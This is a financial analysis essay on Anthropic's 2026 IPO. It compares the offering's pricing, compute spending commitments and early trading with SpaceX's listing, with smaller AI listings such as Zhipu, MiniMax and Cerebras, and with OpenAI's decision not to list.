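In the usual sense of cash burn, Anthropic did not test investors' tolerance the way SpaceX did, because its buyers did not have to sustain a business that was spending more than it earned.

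### The spending still to come

Investors did have to accept very large spending commitments. By the time of its updated prospectus, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some of the total may never be spent, because $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights before the arrangements take effect.

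Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing. To keep to that proportion while meeting the first year's commitments, it would need revenue of:

$69.8 billion ÷ 0.58 = $120 billion

That is an average of $30 billion a quarter, 77% above the third quarter. If revenue instead stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $68 billion for the year, slightly less than the commitments alone. Anthropic's other costs, excluding the donation charges, were about $5.7 billion a quarter, so its spending would exceed its revenue by roughly $25 billion over the year.

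Anthropic could cover such a gap for some time. At the end of September, before the IPO, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But the commitments from October 2027 through 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Williams thought the company would manage easily if revenue kept growing exponentially, but might struggle if demand for its products was nearly saturated.

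Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic was also starting to buy chips for some data centres instead of renting everything, which Tully described as a highly capital-intensive change, so its capital expenditure will probably not stay small. The prospectus warned that losses would continue.

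Investors in November were therefore betting that revenue would arrive before the company had to pay its bills. They had to trust a forecast, while those who bought SpaceX shares in June also had to accept an existing large cash shortfall. If Anthropic's growth slowed, the two attitudes would become hard to distinguish, because its shareholders would then be funding a company much like SpaceX's AI segment, but without a satellite business to help support it.

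### A price above the range but below earlier hopes

Anthropic set its offer price at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had published, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gave the amount raised as a record $81.3 billion. Two additions brought the total to $119.5 billion:

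| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Basic offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Banks' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to business partners | 313 million | $26.0 billion |

Anthropic received $117.6 billion of the proceeds before fees. Existing shareholders sold the remaining shares, worth almost $2 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, each sold more than $280 million of stock.

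The private buyers, who all paid the offer price, were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of TSMC, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). These companies make chips or rent out computing capacity, and Google alone is due to receive about $121 billion under Anthropic's cloud commitments. They have a commercial reason to keep Anthropic well funded, so their $26 billion, more than a fifth of the total raised, is poor evidence of what ordinary shareholders would tolerate. The public offering alone still raised $93.5 billion, more than SpaceX's $86 billion.

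Anthropic priced its shares above the range, which usually signals strong demand, but the range was low by the standards of a month earlier. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which puts the range at roughly $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion. In late October, Tully had expected $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. 吕 reported in early November that some investors were by then considering about $1.5 trillion. Demand was strong at the lower price, but the roadshow did not restore the valuation people had discussed in October.

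Anthropic was also cheaper than SpaceX relative to its sales, at about 40 times the previous year's revenue, compared with roughly 90 times 2025 revenue for SpaceX. But Anthropic's buyers got little more control over spending than SpaceX's had. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes in most shareholder decisions, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic will be able to choose most of the directors.

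### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives the opening price and first close. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) gives the price on 24 November, and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives that week's low and the 30 November close. The December prices come from 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

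| Time | Price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 24 November, early trading | $82.78 | −0.3% |
| Lowest price that week | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 4 December, day's high | $124.17 | +50% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

Anthropic's first-day gain was 2 points smaller than SpaceX's, but it came on a much worse day for the market. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that US indexes were at seven-month lows. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, so Anthropic beat it by about 19 points.

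Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic could also raise its price as orders came in. From the middle of Anthropic's published range to its first close, the increase was:

($97.17 − $74) ÷ $74 = 31%

SpaceX rose 19% from the price it fixed on 3 June. By this measure, investors received Anthropic more warmly, although its banks may have deliberately set the range low. Still, Anthropic's 17% gain is modest for an offering priced above its range. Such shares gained 50% on average in Jay Ritter's records, which mostly cover much smaller companies.

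Anthropic shares fell more than 10% before the market opened on 20 November, during a worldwide sell-off in AI companies (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The suggested causes did not include Anthropic's losses. Bloomberg connected the sell-off with the forced departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and with the chance that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would make data centres harder to approve. Apple's plans for its own AI agent may have hurt Anthropic more directly.

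Some of the weakness seems to have been specific to Anthropic. AI shares rallied on 23 November after Nvidia brought Huang back, but Anthropic's did not. They fell below $83 the next day, their fourth of trading. SpaceX had taken about a month to fall below its offer price, but the market was near its record in early August. Anthropic was trading in a market where both the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones had fallen more than 10% from their peaks.

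The shares recovered just as abruptly, rising 15.9% on 30 November, the day the index company MSCI was due to add them to its global indexes at the close. The analytics firm Intropic had estimated that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer, or 338 million. The shares kept rising for several more days, which the MSCI addition explains less well. They were due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December.

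SpaceX's shares gained about 4% between early trading on 27 November and the close on 4 December, while Anthropic's gained about 25% between the 27 November close and the morning of 4 December. Investors evidently saw the two companies as different bets on AI, even though Anthropic pays SpaceX a good deal in rent.

### What investors took from SpaceX's debut

On the day Anthropic began trading, a comment in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) described the listing much as others had described SpaceX's in June. Investors still needed another barometer five months later, so SpaceX's listing had not settled how much AI spending the stock market would accept.

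Dina reports that Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters on 24 November that Anthropic had probably been overpriced "like most IPOs" and that the market was now discovering the real price. Reuters compared the fall in Anthropic's shares with SpaceX's in July and Facebook's in 2012, when Facebook dropped below its offer price on its second day. Facebook was profitable when it listed, so an early fall in a very large technology company's shares need not be a reaction to the company's losses.

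Fiona Cincotta of the broker StoneX told Reuters that a slowdown in building data centres could limit how fast Anthropic develops. Unlike EMARKETER, she saw the danger to shareholders as too little investment by the industry rather than too much.

Others saw the fall as an opportunity. Cathie Wood's firm ARK bought $90.8 million of Anthropic shares, and Wood spoke of "climbing a wall of worry". Three brokers began coverage with favourable reports around 24 November and set price targets of up to $150, though such targets are weak evidence, as with SpaceX.

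Anthropic's sale differed from SpaceX's in ways that could reflect lessons from June. Anthropic used a price range instead of a fixed price, let staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and offered about 6% of the company to the public, compared with SpaceX's 4.9%. But a price range is normal, and Anthropic had its own reasons to let employees sell, so these choices don't prove that its managers were reacting to SpaceX.

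### Why OpenAI waited

In August, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. The timing may have been connected to the summer fall in SpaceX's share price. Investors had just punished SpaceX for spending ahead of its revenue, and OpenAI was open to the same objection.

OpenAI's reported finances were much weaker than Anthropic's. Press reports put OpenAI's operating loss for the first half of 2025 at $7.8 billion, on revenue of $4.3 billion. For all of 2025, they put revenue at about $13 billion and cash burn at about $8 billion. As a public company, OpenAI would also have had to publish its accounts every quarter, alongside a direct competitor that had reached an operating profit.

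Anthropic's listing is the best evidence that the fall in SpaceX's shares was not the main reason OpenAI did not list. Both companies had filed in the first days of June and watched the same fall, but only Anthropic went on to list, in a worse market than August's. A general loss of appetite for AI shares should have held both back. The difference must lie largely in the companies themselves, most obviously in their finances.

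SpaceX's shares were back above $135 in late October, which could have encouraged OpenAI to list, but OpenAI sought private money instead. In early November, 吕 relayed market reports that OpenAI had cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. 吕 attributed the repricing of AI companies to falling technology shares, more expensive financing for data centres and closer attention to how long the spending takes to pay off.

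Private investors were becoming more careful but had not turned against OpenAI. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would still be 47% above March's $852 billion. If OpenAI can raise money privately on such terms, it has less need to list, however SpaceX's shares perform.

SpaceX may have had a smaller influence. Its August fall could have convinced OpenAI's managers that stock market investors would want revenue to grow faster than spending, which would matter far more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. In that case, SpaceX's reception and OpenAI's finances both contributed to the delay, which suggests that investors' tolerance for losses had limits. The finance chief also left open the possibility of a 2026 listing, so OpenAI may not have changed its plans in August.

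### Smaller listings before June

EMARKETER called SpaceX the first major test of funding for unprofitable AI companies. Two Chinese developers of AI models, Zhipu and MiniMax, had already sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu lost about 2.4 billion yuan ($330 million) in the first half of 2025, roughly 12 times its revenue. MiniMax lost about $510 million in the first nine months of that year, nearly ten times its revenue, though part of that loss was the same kind of accounting charge that inflated Anthropic's net loss.

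Zhipu's shares rose 13% on their first day of trading, and MiniMax's more than doubled. Both companies had larger losses relative to revenue than SpaceX, and neither had Starlink or Musk to reassure investors. Their listings are therefore better examples than SpaceX's of investors backing a loss-making company for its AI alone.

However, the Chinese AI companies that listed in Hong Kong together raised only about $1.2 billion, or 1.4% of what SpaceX raised, so a few enthusiastic funds could have bought all the shares on offer. Investors there may also have wanted these companies for reasons that don't apply in New York, such as the scarcity of listed alternatives to American models.

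Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, raised about $5.5 billion on the Nasdaq in May, and its shares closed their first day 68% above the offer price. It made an operating loss in 2025 but reported a net profit because of a one-off gain. Cerebras sells equipment to companies such as OpenAI, so its shareholders gain when AI developers spend heavily. Their enthusiasm is evidence that they expected this spending to continue, but it does not show that they were willing to fund it themselves.

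The data-centre company CoreWeave had gone public even earlier, in March 2025, with large losses and debts, and raised $1.5 billion. SpaceX was therefore not the first test, but "first major test" is fair if "major" refers to the amount of money, because no company had previously asked the stock market for tens of billions of dollars to spend on AI.

### The companies side by side

The table shows the finances available to investors around the time of each listing, so the periods differ. The OpenAI figures are for 2025. Amounts are in US dollars.

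| Company | Profit or loss | Cash burn | Public offering | First-day return | Price on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $0.33 billion net loss, first half of 2025 | – | $0.6 billion | +13% | – |
| MiniMax | $0.51 billion net loss, nine months of 2025 | – | $0.6 billion | +109% | – |
| Cerebras | operating loss but net profit, 2025 | – | $5.5 billion | +68% | – |
| SpaceX | $2.6 billion operating loss, 2025 | $14.1 billion, 2025 | $86.3 billion | +19% | $132.01, 2% below offer |
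| Anthropic | $1.3 billion operating loss, nine months of 2026 | none; $3.45 billion surplus, first half of 2026 | $93.5 billion | +17% | $114.44 in the morning, 38% above offer |
| OpenAI | $7.8 billion operating loss, first half of 2025 | about $8 billion, 2025 | not listed | – | – |

All five listed companies rose on their first day, which sounds more impressive than it is. In Ritter's American records about one new share in six closes its first day below the offer price. If each of the five had the usual five-in-six chance of avoiding that, and they were independent of one another, the chance that all five would do so is:

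(5 ÷ 6)⁵ = 40%

The result would be fairly unremarkable even if investors did not especially favor AI. The five were also not independent, since the same hopes for AI affected them all.

SpaceX's first-day gain of 19% was close to Anthropic's 17%, but the long-run average for all IPOs, also 19%, would have given the same forecast. This fits Lowry and Schwert's finding that recent first-day returns don't help to predict a particular company's. SpaceX's later trading didn't help to predict Anthropic's either. SpaceX's shares climbed to a record two trading days after the debut and then halved over the summer, whereas Anthropic's fell immediately and reached a record in their third week.

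The companies that listed are also a selective group. OpenAI, which did not list, had the largest reported losses of the three big American developers that planned to sell shares in 2026, and it had no profitable sister business. If it had listed in August and done badly, the record would look quite different.

Anthropic had neither a satellite business like Starlink to cover its costs nor Elon Musk's following, but it raised more from the public than SpaceX did, in a falling market. A company could therefore raise that much money for AI without either advantage. SpaceX might still have needed one or both, because it was burning cash faster than Anthropic.
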